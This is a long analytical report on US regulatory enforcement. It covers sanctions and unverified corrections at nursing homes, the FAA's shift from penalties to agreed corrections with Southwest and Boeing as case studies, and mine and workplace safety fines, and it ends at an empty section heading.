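GAO's web page for the 2007 study lists what happened to each recommendation. In June 2007 CMS issued guidance to make the size of fines more consistent. That August it proposed changing the law so that it could collect fines before appeals ended. It also linked its databases and made room for 10% more homes in a programme that inspects the worst homes more often. Since July 2011 its public website has shown each home's fines and payment suspensions.

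CMS did not adopt the recommendations that would have made it harder to escape a sanction through a temporary correction. In 2007 it agreed that homes that repeatedly harm residents should not escape immediate sanctions, but it took only partial steps and told GAO in 2015 that it planned nothing further. In 2009 it declined to encourage earlier payment stops or tighten the criteria for expulsion because it considered its guidance adequate.

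### Sanctions since then

In 2019, ten years later, GAO reported that abuse findings had more than doubled, from 430 in 2013 to 875 in 2017, and that 373 of the 2017 findings involved actual harm or immediate jeopardy. The table adds minor findings on infection control from GAO's *Protecting Nursing Home Residents from Infections like COVID-19*.

| Findings | Sanction took effect | Sanction imposed, then dropped | No sanction |
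|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse, 2017 | 7.4% | 31.4% | 61.1% |
| Abuse with harm or immediate jeopardy, 2017 | 13.7% | 21.7% | 64.6% |
| Infection control, graded not severe, 2013–2017 | 1% | 31% | 67% |

A severe grade nearly doubled the chance that a sanction for abuse took effect, but almost two-thirds of severe findings still led to no federal sanction. CMS dropped sanctions mainly because homes had come into compliance before the starting date. Those cases count as violations corrected without a penalty if the correction was real and lasted. Corrections of infection control violations often did not last. GAO found in 2020 that 48% of the homes with infection control findings had them in consecutive years. Inspectors graded 99% of infection control findings as not severe.

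Most federal sanctions against nursing homes are now fines. *Just a Slap on the Wrist?* (Schumacher, 2026), a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government, reports 8,402 fines in 2023, which totalled $204 million and made up 74% of all federal sanctions. Fines charged for each day of a violation averaged $30,720 in total, and single fines averaged $10,170. Among 3,745 penalised homes, the year's fines came to less than 0.25% of patient revenue for more than half, but exceeded 2% for 225.

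Most findings are graded too low to be considered for a fine. The Long Term Care Community Coalition (2026), an advocacy group, analysed about three years of federal data and counted 419,400 findings, of which 5.7% were graded G or above. It considers a penalty extremely unlikely below that level. It reports $480 million in fines, averaging $32,364 each, which implies about 14,800 fines. There were also 2,627 payment stops. If each sanction matched one finding, about 4% of findings would have led to a sanction, but one fine can cover all the findings from a visit. Schumacher's count for 2023 alone is more than half of the coalition's three-year figure, perhaps because it includes fines that CMS later withdrew.

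Enforcement varies widely by state. Illinois and New York each have about 4.5% of the country's nursing homes, but in 2023 Illinois homes were fined almost $30 million and New York homes $3.4 million. Some of the variation begins with how inspectors grade findings. In the coalition's data, 1.6% of findings in Nevada were graded G or above, against 14.0% in South Dakota. GAO found similar gaps in 2005 and thought inconsistent inspection was a more likely cause than real differences in care. A home in a lenient state can therefore avoid a penalty without correcting anything, because its inspectors grade harmful violations too low.

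In 2017 the Trump administration made a single fine the normal penalty instead of daily fines, which cut many totals from hundreds of thousands of dollars to at most $22,000, according to Medical Xpress (2021). CMS withdrew that guidance in July 2021 and let regulators choose daily fines again, McKnight's reported. In 2025 CMS ended its stricter enforcement rules for infection-control findings, according to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *CMS Memo Updates*. A CMS memo that September covered the projects for residents that fines help fund (CMS, 2025).

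Whether heavier fines would improve care is disputed. Some nursing home doctors argue that fines take money from homes that are already struggling, and Schumacher cites an estimate that 21% of homes make no profit. Other health professionals and advocates reply that homes ignore violations that cost them nothing. Schumacher found little research on the question, partly because bad homes receive more fines, which makes the effect of fines hard to measure.

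### Corrections without evidence

When CMS drops a sanction because a nursing home has corrected the violation, the result is good only if the home actually corrected it. The FDA often returned late to food plants to check for corrections. Several state agencies did not ask nursing homes for any evidence of correction for many findings.

A state agency must verify that a home has corrected every finding graded D or above before certifying that the home is compliant again. Inspectors must return in person for the more serious findings, but for the others the agency can check documents such as repair invoices or training attendance sheets. HHS OIG's *CMS Guidance to State Survey Agencies on Verifying Correction of Deficiencies* (2019) summarizes audits of these checks in nine states. In each state, auditors selected 100 findings from a single year between 2012 and 2016, 70 less serious and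 30 more serious, and searched the agency's files for proof that it had verified the corrections.

Oregon and Missouri had verified corrections properly, but the other seven states lacked adequate evidence of having done so for 326 of 700 findings (47%). The share was 60% for less serious findings (294 of 490) and 15% for more serious ones (32 of 210). The estimated share ranged from 5% to 92% by state.

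The 47% probably understates the problem, because serious findings made up 30% of the sample but are much rarer among all findings. In its audit of Florida, for example, HHS OIG found that 18 of the 100 sampled findings lacked evidence, but it estimated that 585 of 2,381, or 25%, lacked evidence statewide.

In six of the seven states, the usual practice for less serious findings was to accept the home's plan of correction as proof that it had fixed the problem. The plan is the home's own statement of what it has done or will do, and CMS calls it an "allegation of compliance" in its manual. In one case, a nursing assistant had physically restrained a resident. The home wrote that it had dismissed the assistant and retrained its staff, but the state agency had no record of the dismissal and no attendance sheets from the training. At one agency, staff in two field offices said they accepted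 plans even for findings of actual harm. Missing evidence does not prove that a home did nothing, and staff in three states blamed technical faults in the federal software, which they said had lost files or failed to upload them.

This weakens the sanctions too. CMS's manual requires regulators to verify compliance before lifting a sanction, but where they accepted a plan as verification, the home's promise alone could be enough to lift it. Four of the six agencies said they checked all findings in person if a home also had serious ones, so the risk was greatest at homes whose findings were all less serious.

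CMS told the auditors that states could rely on a plan alone for less serious findings. HHS OIG disagreed and asked CMS to reconsider. CMS accepted the recommendation but promised only to review its guidance, considering the burden on homes and state agencies' workload. In a later study of how CMS deals with states that inspect poorly, HHS OIG (2022) again listed unverified corrections among the known problems.

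## Airlines and aircraft makers: correction preferred to penalties

Nursing homes often avoid a penalty by correcting a violation, or by promising to. Correction without a penalty is the stated aim of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, pilots, airports and aircraft makers in the United States. In 2015 it told its inspectors to settle most violations by agreeing a remedy with whoever broke the rule. It closed 9,079 enforcement actions in 2012 and 2,661 in 2019, a fall of 71%. There are good arguments for the policy, but it depends on inspectors checking each correction and noticing when a violation returns, and at Southwest Airlines and Boeing they often did neither.

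### Before 2015: unrecorded problems and reduced fines

The older system used more penalties, but few findings led to one. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1998) covers fiscal years 1990 to 1996, when the FAA's safety and security offices carried out about 2 million inspections and reported no problems in nearly 96% of them. GAO doubted that this figure reflected actual compliance. It surveyed 600 safety inspectors, and 35% said that in 1996 they had reported half or fewer of the problems they saw, although FAA guidance required them to report every one. Some inspectors disagreed about what the guidance required, and others wrote nothing down if they could get the problem fixed informally.

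If inspectors record half of the problems they see and 10% of findings lead to a penalty, only 5% of the problems they see lead to a penalty. Inspectors also missed problems because many inspections were brief and unstructured. In 1996 the security office began combining set task lists with unannounced tests, and the share of its inspections that found violations rose from 9% to 19%.

Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) safety inspectors opened 25,392 enforcement cases from 88,912 inspections that found problems, or 29%. Not every problem was a violation, but 66% of inspectors said they did not open cases because of the paperwork, especially for minor violations. The FAA resolved almost 121,000 cases from all sources. About 34% ended in legal action, such as a fine or a suspended certificate, 46% in administrative action, such as a warning notice, and 19% in no action. The FAA's lawyers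 reduced the fine in about 80% of civil penalty cases and dropped it in a third. The median final fine was 25% of what inspectors had proposed. The agency suspended small operators and individuals but no major or national airline.

GAO could not tell whether any of this improved compliance, because the FAA had not followed up on corrections. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, replied that the airlines' safety record was a better measure than inspection results.

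### When an inspector may settle a violation

The FAA announced its new policy in June 2015 as the Compliance Philosophy and renamed it the Compliance Program in 2018. Inspectors can now respond to a violation in three ways. A compliance action is counselling, training or an agreed change to a procedure. An administrative action is a warning letter or a letter of correction. Legal enforcement includes fines and the suspension or revocation of a certificate that a pilot or company needs to operate.

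Inspectors may use a compliance action if the person or company is willing and able to comply and the case does not call for anything stronger. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020), a study of the programme that Congress requested, lists the conduct that inspectors must refer for legal enforcement:

- intentional violations
- reckless violations
- failure to complete a corrective action
- creating or threatening to create an unacceptable risk to safety
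- violations for which a law or regulation expressly requires legal action

Inspectors must also refer anyone whose conduct shows a lack of the care, judgement or responsibility needed to hold a certificate. For repeated violations, the agency-wide order lets them choose whether to refer. Managers review the inspector's recommendation, and lawyers in the FAA's Enforcement Division decide whether to begin a legal case.

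The earlier rules also allowed informal settlement, but only if the case met eight conditions and the inspector rated the risk as low. Among other conditions, the violation had to be inadvertent and there could be no trend of noncompliance. Officials in three of the seven field offices GAO interviewed said the old procedure had pushed them towards enforcement.

### What changed after 2015

The table gives the enforcement actions each office closed in fiscal years 2012 and 2019.

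| FAA office | 2012 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Standards (airlines, pilots, mechanics) | 4,998 | 881 | −82% |
| Hazardous Materials Safety | 1,788 | 578 | −68% |
| Drug Abatement | 1,289 | 345 | −73% |
| National Security Programs and Incident Response | 579 | 378 | −35% |
| Aircraft Certification (aircraft and parts makers) | 280 | 28 | −90% |
| Medical Certification | 142 | 451 | +218% |
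| Airport Safety and Standards | 3 | 0 | −100% |

Compliance actions rose after 2015 in the three offices whose records GAO examined, including Flight Standards. The fall in enforcement was mostly a fall in administrative actions, such as warning letters, which GAO counts as enforcement along with fines and suspensions. Administrative actions dropped from more than 6,000 a year to under 2,000, while legal enforcement actions fell only slightly. Most of the change was therefore from written warnings to agreed corrections.

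Fines became rarer, however. The FAA closed 964 cases with a final fine in 2012 and 400 in 2019, and total fines fell from $28.3 million to $10.2 million. A rise in medical cases, which FAA officials linked to a new medical scheme for private pilots, probably offset part of this drop in the total number of legal enforcement cases. The median fine was roughly $5,000 to $6,000 in most years, and the median suspension rose from 60 to 90 days.

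The FAA expected to close cases faster, but it did not. Administrative actions took about as long as before and legal actions took longer, which officials attributed partly to more complex cases. Compliance actions did not get faster between 2016 and 2019 either. The FAA must propose a fine within two years of the apparent violation, so it can lose the chance if an inspector waits too long for a voluntary correction.

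In 2020 the FAA had no office responsible for the programme across the agency, and it had neither evaluated the programme's effect on safety nor planned to. Three of its eight safety offices had begun their own evaluations, and one office with no plans for an evaluation said it had not been told to do one. GAO now lists its three recommendations as implemented. The FAA created an executive council to oversee the programme in 2021 and had resumed central data collection by 2022. In May 2025 it showed GAO that it had completed annual assessments over the previous four years. The FAA reported the results only internally and GAO's summary does not include them, so outsiders still cannot tell whether the policy has made flying safer.

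### The case for cooperation

Inspectors see only a small part of what happens in aviation. Fatal accidents are so rare that the FAA has to learn from minor errors, and the people who know about those errors are often the ones who made them. An airline that expects to be fined for its errors has a reason not to report them. FAA officials told GAO that companies had hidden problems in the past because inspectors could use anything the companies shared to start an enforcement case.

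The FAA has a separate voluntary disclosure scheme for the same reason. A company avoids a fine if it promptly reports an inadvertent violation, stops it at once and develops a lasting fix. Boeing itself disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 cases that the FAA handled at the company in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. Without those disclosures, the agency would have had only about 400 cases.

Cooperation can also fix causes that a fine would not. One industry association described a pilot who crossed the line where aircraft must stop before a runway, then explained the mistake and sought more training under the new policy. Under the old one, it said, the inspector would have suspended the pilot's certificate, perhaps without any further training. In another case, an airline reported many instances of the wrong parts being fitted to an aircraft, and an FAA team traced some of them to an overly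 complicated parts catalogue. After the airline and the FAA dealt with the catalogue, the airline reported fewer errors and could share the remedy with others. A fine could have led to the same discovery only if someone had found the errors first.

The weakness of the old enforcement system also supports preferring correction, since a prompt repair is clearly better than a small fine two years later. Legal cases closed in the early 1990s took 15 months to three years on average, depending on the type, and negotiation reduced most fines. Fewer than a third of the inspectors GAO surveyed in 1997 called the enforcement process an excellent or good way to foster compliance.

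The FAA was enthusiastic about the policy. Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Enforcement Actions Decline Under 'Compliance Philosophy'* (2017) reports a speech in which the agency's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, said the FAA had corrected more than 8,000 safety issues without enforcement in two years. Officials in five of seven field offices told GAO that compliance had improved, and so did 8 of 13 industry associations and other organisations. But they supported this view almost entirely with examples, and industry has an interest in a policy with fewer fines.

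### Where the policy can fail

Agreed corrections depend on the threat of a harsher response if the company does not follow through. Allegiant Air's maintenance contractor failed to complete required inspections for 20 months, even though FAA inspectors had issued compliance actions for the violation. The FAA never took enforcement action, although its guidance called for it when a company was unwilling or unable to fix a problem.

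The FAA also needs enough staff to check corrections. The department's inspector general audited the FAA's oversight of maintenance at United Airlines between May 2024 and December 2025. The Independent's *US audit finds gaps in the FAA's oversight of United Airlines maintenance* reports that managers told inspectors to do some inspections by video or other remote means when they lacked staff or travel money, although FAA policy was to postpone them. The office overseeing United had 33% of its posts vacant, according to AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United*, and some inspectors did not know they could ask for the airline's safety data. The FAA accepted most of the recommendations and promised action by the end of 2026.

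A preference for settlement may also spread to cases where little is left to correct. During the government shutdown in late 2025, the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 airports and threatened fines of up to $75,000 for each flight over the limit. Reuters' *FAA closes probe into airline compliance with shutdown flight cuts* (2026) cites data showing that airlines cancelled 0.25% of flights on the order's last full day, when it required 3%. The FAA found all but one airline in "substantial compliance", gave that one an administrative warning and sought no fines. The staffing emergency was over by then, so leniency did little harm to safety, but airlines may take the next order less seriously. Researchers have tested more directly whether penalties prevent harm, in studies of mines and other workplaces.

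### Southwest Airlines: nearly two years out of compliance

Southwest, one of the largest American airlines, had paid penalties for violations under the old policy. In 2014 the FAA proposed a $12 million fine over repairs to 44 of its Boeing 737s, according to MPR News' *FAA proposes to fine Southwest Airlines $12M* (2014). The airline later agreed to pay $2.8 million to settle a government lawsuit over its 737 maintenance, together with other pending cases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Southwest Airlines Agrees to Pay $2.8 Million to Settle Action*, the agreement also included up to $5.5 million in deferred penalties and required the airline to control its outside maintenance firms more closely.

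The outcome was different in 2018. That January the FAA learned that Southwest was giving its pilots wrong figures for the weight and balance of their aircraft, which affect whether a plane can take off and land safely. Workers counted and loaded bags by hand, and gate agents typed the numbers into a computer. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020), pilots' reports had already prompted the FAA to open an investigation when Southwest voluntarily disclosed the problem in February. The FAA and Southwest agreed that the airline would audit a quarter of its daily flights, investigate any error above 300 pounds and keep reporting errors above 1,500 pounds as voluntary disclosures.

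Inspectors did not check that Southwest kept to the agreement. Between March 2018 and July 2019 there were more than 4,000 errors of 300 pounds or more. Each month had between 7 and 24 errors above 1,500 pounds, a threshold that came from Southwest's own analysis of what was safe. The largest error was nearly 7,000 pounds. The disclosure scheme required a company to stop a violation immediately, but inspectors kept accepting reports of one that had not stopped, and let the airline file repeated events under a single disclosure. The lead inspector reasoned that the risk was low and that a single disclosure would save paperwork.

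Errors were declining but still occurring when the FAA closed the investigation without enforcement action. The inspector general concluded that the agency had broken its own guidance, so the Southwest case is weak evidence against the policy as written. It is better evidence about officials' discretion in applying it. An uncompleted correction should have gone to legal enforcement, but the officials who had to declare it uncompleted had agreed to the extensions.

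The same report examined 88 used aircraft that Southwest had bought, mostly from foreign airlines. Checking that such an aircraft meets American standards normally takes three to four weeks. Private individuals authorised by the FAA approved 71 of the 88 on the day Southwest submitted them, relying on the airline's summaries instead of reviewing the full records. From 2017, FAA inspectors found undocumented major repairs and other gaps. Southwest flew more than 150,000 flights on aircraft with deficiencies that the approvals had missed. The FAA let Southwest keep flying them because it accepted the airline's argument that the risk was low.

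Southwest told Fox News that it "adamantly" disagreed with the report's remarks on its safety culture. In January 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed fining the airline $3.92 million over a separate weight problem. Southwest had operated 21,505 flights in the summer of 2018 with wrong figures for the aircraft's own weight or balance, so the fine came to about $182 a flight. The airline blamed a data transfer between computer systems and said it had reported the error itself, according to AJOT's *Southwest Air hit with $3.9 million fine for weight breaches*. The FAA had by then reassigned three managers at the office that oversaw Southwest, partly because of the weight problems. The FAA (2026) was still proposing fines against the airline in April 2026, when it sought $304,272 over missed follow-up drug and alcohol tests for 11 employees.

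### Boeing: 107 findings, three of them systemic

The FAA authorizes some Boeing employees to act on its behalf, for example by inspecting aircraft and issuing certificates that they are fit to fly. These employees must be free of pressure from the rest of the company. The FAA took back the power to issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) reports that the FAA did more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, when the minimum was 54. But inspectors chose what to check based on their own experience and mostly worked the weekday first shift. Their database recorded which processes they had checked only if they found a violation, so the FAA could not calculate how often any process failed.

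Boeing had to look for the root cause of a finding only if inspectors classified it as systemic rather than isolated, and FAA guidance defined both terms vaguely. Inspectors recorded 107 findings on inspection and testing at the 737 factory and classified three of them as systemic. One of the findings they classified as isolated concerned faulty work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft it built. In one audit in February 2023, an inspector recorded five violations in the handling and storage of parts and classified all five as isolated. Boeing corrected them at once, and the FAA did not ask why they had happened.

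The rules for aircraft makers were stricter than the agency-wide order in requiring inspectors to take administrative or legal action for repeat violations. But inspectors could not easily tell when this requirement applied, because the case system made it hard to find earlier violations of the same kind. Nor did the system easily show the next deadline or how many extensions Boeing had received, so inspectors relied on spreadsheets, calendar reminders and memory. Problems with misplaced tools and stray debris kept returning, but inspectors did not treat them as repeats. At least three times, the FAA accepted an outdated "mindset" as the root cause of a supplier's violations, then approved corrections to inspection processes that did not address the mindset.

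The 787 had a similar problem on a larger scale. A maker of aircraft parts should inspect an early item from a production run to prove that its process works, and repeat the inspection until the item passes. Only one of the seven fuselage sections had a complete inspection, and it was the only one without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier first attempted the inspection on its 534th section. Boeing concentrated on reworking finished aircraft and changing processes without proving that the changed processes worked. Losses from rework exceeded $5.8 billion.

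The FAA was slow to review reports of pressure on the employees who acted for it. Boeing had reported 34 allegations, of which the FAA had closed 14 after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. In August 2023, FAA managers who did not know about these open investigations began a request to give Boeing back its power to certify aircraft. The official who drafted the request saw steady improvement in quality, but the inspector general ran a regression on the same data and found that problems per final inspection of the 737 had risen by 0.091 a month between December 2020 and July 2023, a total of nearly three per aircraft.

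Senior officials had not approved the request when, on 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Boeing had delivered the plane two months earlier without the four bolts that should have held the panel. No one died. The inspector general treated the accident as further evidence of continuing quality problems but did not link it to any one of the 107 findings.

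The FAA then acted much more forcefully, grounding 171 aircraft for inspection, limiting 737 production to 38 a month and giving Boeing 90 days to produce an improvement plan. It also made more unannounced audits and met Boeing's executives monthly to review progress. The production limit lasted until October 2025, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026), and it probably cost Boeing far more than any fine.

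In September 2025, 20 months after the accident, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. These included hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Boeing's 737 factory and at the plant of Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages. Boeing had also presented two aircraft for certification that were not airworthy, and one of its employees had pressed a colleague, who was acting for the FAA, to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague had judged noncompliant. The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority, so legal limits explain the small penalty at least as much as the agency's leniency does.

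Boeing paid the US$3.1 million fine in full in January 2026, but the public learned of it only in September, from Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate investigation of the company, had called such fines a cost of doing business. Infobae reports that in July 2026 the FAA gave Boeing back the power to certify the 737 MAX and the 787.

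The inspector general had made 16 recommendations in 2024, including measurable criteria for returning that power, a clearer definition of systemic findings and a case system that can identify repeats. The FAA agreed to all of them. In November 2026 the inspector general opened another audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft makers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

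## Mines and other workplaces: mandatory penalties and their effect on injuries

The FAA's Compliance Program lets aviation inspectors settle most violations without a penalty, but American mine inspectors cannot do this. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 requires them to write a citation for every violation they see, and their agency, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), must then assess a fine. Almost every finding in a mine therefore leads to a penalty, compared with about one in forty on the railroads. Enforcement falls short at other steps, mostly in checking that the mine has removed the hazard.

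It is unclear whether the fines have made mines safer. The evidence on how penalties affect injuries is better for factories and other workplaces, where regulators picked some of their inspections by lottery.

### From citation to fine

About 327,000 people worked at nearly 12,700 American mines in 2024, and 28 workers died in mining accidents, according to GAO's September 2025 report *Mine Safety*. MSHA must inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice.

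An inspector who sees a violation writes a citation with a deadline for removing the hazard. The inspector also grades how serious the hazard is and how negligent the mine operator was. A violation that is reasonably likely to cause a fairly serious injury or illness counts as "significant and substantial". MSHA's assessment office calculates the fine from these grades, the size of the business, its earlier violations and its willingness to correct the new one. If the operator asks, the office also considers whether the fine would put the company out of business.

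An operator who pays the fine must still fix the hazard, and an inspector must confirm that it is gone before closing the citation. Operators who meet the deadline get a discount on the fine, and those who miss it can be fined for each day of delay. If the hazard is still there at a follow-up inspection after the deadline, the inspector must either extend the deadline or issue a withdrawal order, which takes miners out of the affected area until the operator fixes the hazard.

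Most fines are small. The Labor Department Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Needs to Improve Its Civil Penalty Collection Practices* (2011) reports 174,354 violations and $137.0 million in fines for 2009, an average of about $790 per violation.

### Withdrawn, reduced and forgotten fines

Between January 2013 and September 2019, MSHA inspectors recorded more than 736,000 violations. MSHA withdrew 12,278 of them, or 1.7%, according to the Labor Department Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Can Improve How Violations Are Issued, Terminated, Modified, and Vacated* (2021). Some withdrawals were harmless, such as those that removed duplicates. More than a fifth of the withdrawals had no recorded reason or only a vague one, such as "issued in error", so an outsider cannot tell whether they were justified.

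Many withdrawals and reductions begin with an informal conference, where an operator can dispute a finding before MSHA sets the fine. The Labor Department Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Can Improve Its Pre-Assessment Conferencing Program* (2019) examined a random sample of conferences covering 515 violations. MSHA upheld 269 of these, modified 130 and withdrew 33, and the other 83 had some other result. A modified finding still stands, but a lower negligence grade means a lower fine. In three-quarters of the files with a modified or withdrawn violation, auditors found no clear and specific reason for the decision. Operators requested conferences on 22,707 violations in about four years, roughly 5% of those inspectors wrote in that time.

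Operators can also contest a fine before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent agency whose judges hear disputes and approve settlements. It received 1,877 new cases in fiscal year 2024 and decided or settled 2,013. Caseloads were far higher after Congress raised fines in 2006, inspectors wrote more citations, and MSHA stopped holding conferences until an operator had contested the fine. By the end of 2010, almost 90,000 cases were waiting. MSHA resumed holding conferences before contests in 2011, and the backlog began to fall.

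MSHA assessed $283.4 million in fines in calendar years 2009 and 2010, but only $147.1 million became final in fiscal years 2009 and 2010, which began and ended three months earlier. Some of the gap reflects reductions, but much of it was probably fines in the backlog waiting for a judge. Raising a mandatory fine gives operators more reason to contest it, which delays the penalty.

MSHA also overlooked some fines. Its computer system did not produce a fine until someone marked the violation as ready, and managers did not look for unmarked violations. In January 2008 MSHA reported more than 5,000 violations from 1995 to 2006 for which it had never assessed a fine. The corrected count was 4,973. A five-year legal limit had expired for most of them, and MSHA closed 97% without a penalty. It fined operators for the other 134 and had collected $61,409 by June 2011. The system now marks every violation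 automatically within about six months.

If inspectors cited violations at about the same rate then as in the 2010s, the forgotten violations were about 0.4% of the total. After subtracting these and the withdrawals, roughly 98% of mine violations lead to a fine of some size.

That rate covers only the violations that inspectors see. MSHA left nearly 1,600 mandatory inspections unfinished between fiscal years 2018 and 2021 while reporting a completion rate of almost 100%, according to the National Law Review's *MSHA Faces Significant Challenges*. Safety+Health, a trade magazine, reports that 176 mines went at least two years in a row without an inspection after MSHA changed its rules for mines that inspectors could not enter at first.

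### Late checks that the hazard had gone

The 2021 audit also compared the deadline for each correction with the date an inspector confirmed it. The comparison covered 706,007 citations and "safeguards", which are notices about hazards in moving people and materials and carry no fine. Inspectors closed 218,354 of them, or 31%, after the deadline.

| Days after the deadline | All late closures | Significant and substantial |
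|---|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | 199,802 | 48,399 |
| 14 to 29 | 17,685 | 4,362 |
| 30 or more | 867 | 204 |
| Total | 218,354 | 52,965 |

Most delays in checking corrections at mines were short. Mine inspectors confirmed about 97% of corrections within two weeks of the deadline, while the FDA did not return within six months to 91% of the food plants it had given its worst grade. The main cause of the delays at mines was that inspectors cover several mines over a large area.

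In its published reply, MSHA objected that the auditors treated every open citation as a remaining hazard. The operator has to remove the hazard by the deadline, and the inspector's visit only confirms the removal. The objection is fair, and the data on withdrawal orders give it some support. Inspectors issued 2,710 of these orders after a deadline had passed, equal to about 1% of the late closures. The share of hazards still present must have been higher, because inspectors could extend the deadline instead, but nothing in the audit suggests that most operators removed hazards late.

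The extensions are a bigger problem for the figures than the late visits. Managers can hold inspectors to account for late closures, but an extension sets a new deadline. Auditors found more than 190 extensions that suited MSHA or had no reasonable basis. One inspector wrote that the extra time was "to allow an inspector to verify the abatement of the hazard". MSHA's own reviewers had found the same problem after an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010 at Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia, where 45 of 49 extensions were too long or had no documented reason. Managers received reports on overdue citations, but these left out extended citations.

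Overly long deadlines hide late checks in the same way. One inspector gave an operator 1,097 days to repair a truck's seat belts, and the operator repaired them in two. Some of the strangest dates were typing errors, but deadlines for missing first-aid materials alone ranged from the same day to a year. The true share of late checks is therefore probably above 31%.

MSHA also objected to the auditors' statement that inspectors had made errors in writing up "thousands" of violations. The auditors had found about 7,000 such violations, which MSHA put at less than 1% of 736,000. But they had tested only about 45,000, so the error rate among those was about 16%. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of the error rate for all violations, because the auditors used their judgement to choose which ones to test. MSHA generally agreed with all ten recommendations, but according to AIHA (2026),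 an association of workplace health specialists, a later inspector general's report still listed late checks among MSHA's problems.

### Fines and mine safety

The Labor Department Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Did Not Evaluate Whether Civil Monetary Penalties Effectively Deterred Unsafe Mine Operations* (2019) looked for signs that the fines worked. MSHA had assessed more than $1 billion from 2000 to 2017 and collected about 90% of it. Operators had corrected 99% of their violations but kept committing new ones. Among 15,954 operators with severe violations, 73% of those who paid their fines and 77% of those who did not had severe violations again in other years. The auditors found no correlation between the share of fines that operators paid and their average number of accidents causing death or permanent injury. The operators with the most such accidents had paid more than 99% of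 their fines, but not all.

The auditors concluded that the fines did not appear to deter unsafe mining. Their data cannot settle this, for several reasons.

First, they counted accidents without adjusting for company size. A company with thousands of miners will have more accidents than a quarry with five workers, even if it is safer. It will also have more fines, and is more likely to have left at least one unpaid. The group that paid almost everything may just be the largest companies. MSHA normally uses a rate based on hours worked, which avoids this problem.

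The comparison also leaves out operators who were not fined. It shows whether operators who pay their fines behave differently from those who do not, but not whether fines change behaviour. If fines made every operator more careful, payers and non-payers could still look alike. The law penalises every violation, so there are few unpenalised ones to compare with. Over 18 years, with two to four full inspections a year, almost any sizeable operator would have a second severe violation.

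In 2014, by contrast, the radio network NPR found that mines with unpaid fines had injury rates 50% higher than mines that paid. According to MPR News' *Mines no safer despite $1 billion in fines, federal audit says* (2019), NPR used injury rates for individual mines, and only for the time when the fines were unpaid, whereas the auditors grouped mines by company. But NPR's result is also a correlation. An operator that is short of money may skip both the fines and the repairs, and then making it pay would not make the mine safer.

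Wes Addington, a lawyer at the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center in Kentucky, called the audit superficial but agreed that fines had become a cost of doing business, which he said was because they were too low. The data fit his explanation and the view that fines do not work equally well. MSHA had not measured the effect of fines itself, and told the auditors that it was too hard to separate from the effect of its other work.

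MSHA has a stronger way to collect fines, which is to order miners out of a mine whose operator will not pay. It did this only twice between 2012 and 2017, but it closed 15 mines in 2018 and three in 2019. Eight of those 18 mines had no uncorrected violations at the time, so closing them enforced a debt but removed no known hazard. MSHA says it cannot legally stop someone who owes fines from opening another mine, and one operator who owed $34,000 did so in May 2017.

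### Smaller fines and fewer inspectors at other workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also part of the Labor Department, covers most other private workplaces and inspects them far less often. OSHA and its state partners expected to have about 1,720 inspectors in 2026 for 144 million workers, or one for every 84,000, according to Mining Connection. The number of federal inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025.

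OSHA usually reduces its fines before issuing them. It starts with an amount based on the seriousness of the violation, then applies discounts for small size, good faith and a clean record. In July 2025 it expanded the discounts. The 70% reduction, previously limited to employers with up to 10 workers, now covers those with up to 25. Employers that start to fix a hazard immediately get 15% off, and those with no recent serious violations get 20%. The maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550 that year, so the size discount alone would cut it to $4,965. The employer can then meet the local OSHA director and settle for less, or contest the citation before an independent commission.

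OSHA has long made these reductions. In *The evidence is in*, an article from about 2012, a researcher named Foley put the average fine at $500 or $600, when the maximum was $7,000.

For most corrections, OSHA relies on the employer's word, much as state agencies did with nursing homes. The employer must certify within ten days of the deadline that it has removed the hazard, unless the inspector saw the repair during the visit. For more serious violations, it must also send evidence, such as photographs or repair bills. OSHA can return to check, but it has too few inspectors to do so routinely.

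### How selection bias can mislead

Regulators do not choose workplaces to inspect or fine at random, so simply comparing those workplaces with others can overstate or understate the effect on injuries. The economist David Levine explained this problem to a House subcommittee in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012).

Inspectors often go to workplaces that have had accidents or complaints. Those workplaces have more injuries than others, so inspections can seem useless or even harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit can instead make inspections seem more effective than they are. Suppose a factory that normally has ten injuries a year has twenty in one unlucky year, and inspectors visit. The next year it has ten again, as it would have without the visit.

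Enforcement can also change the injury records. OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, and the injury rates that very large factories reported then more than doubled. Most of that rise probably came from better reporting. The stronger studies instead use claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, because an OSHA inspection gives no one a reason to record those claims differently.

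The effect of fines is also hard to measure. Inspectors can only fine an employer after finding a violation, so the fined workplaces are those with something to fix. If injuries fall at fined workplaces and stay level at the others, the fines may have caused the difference, or the others may have had little to improve.

### Inspections with and without a fine

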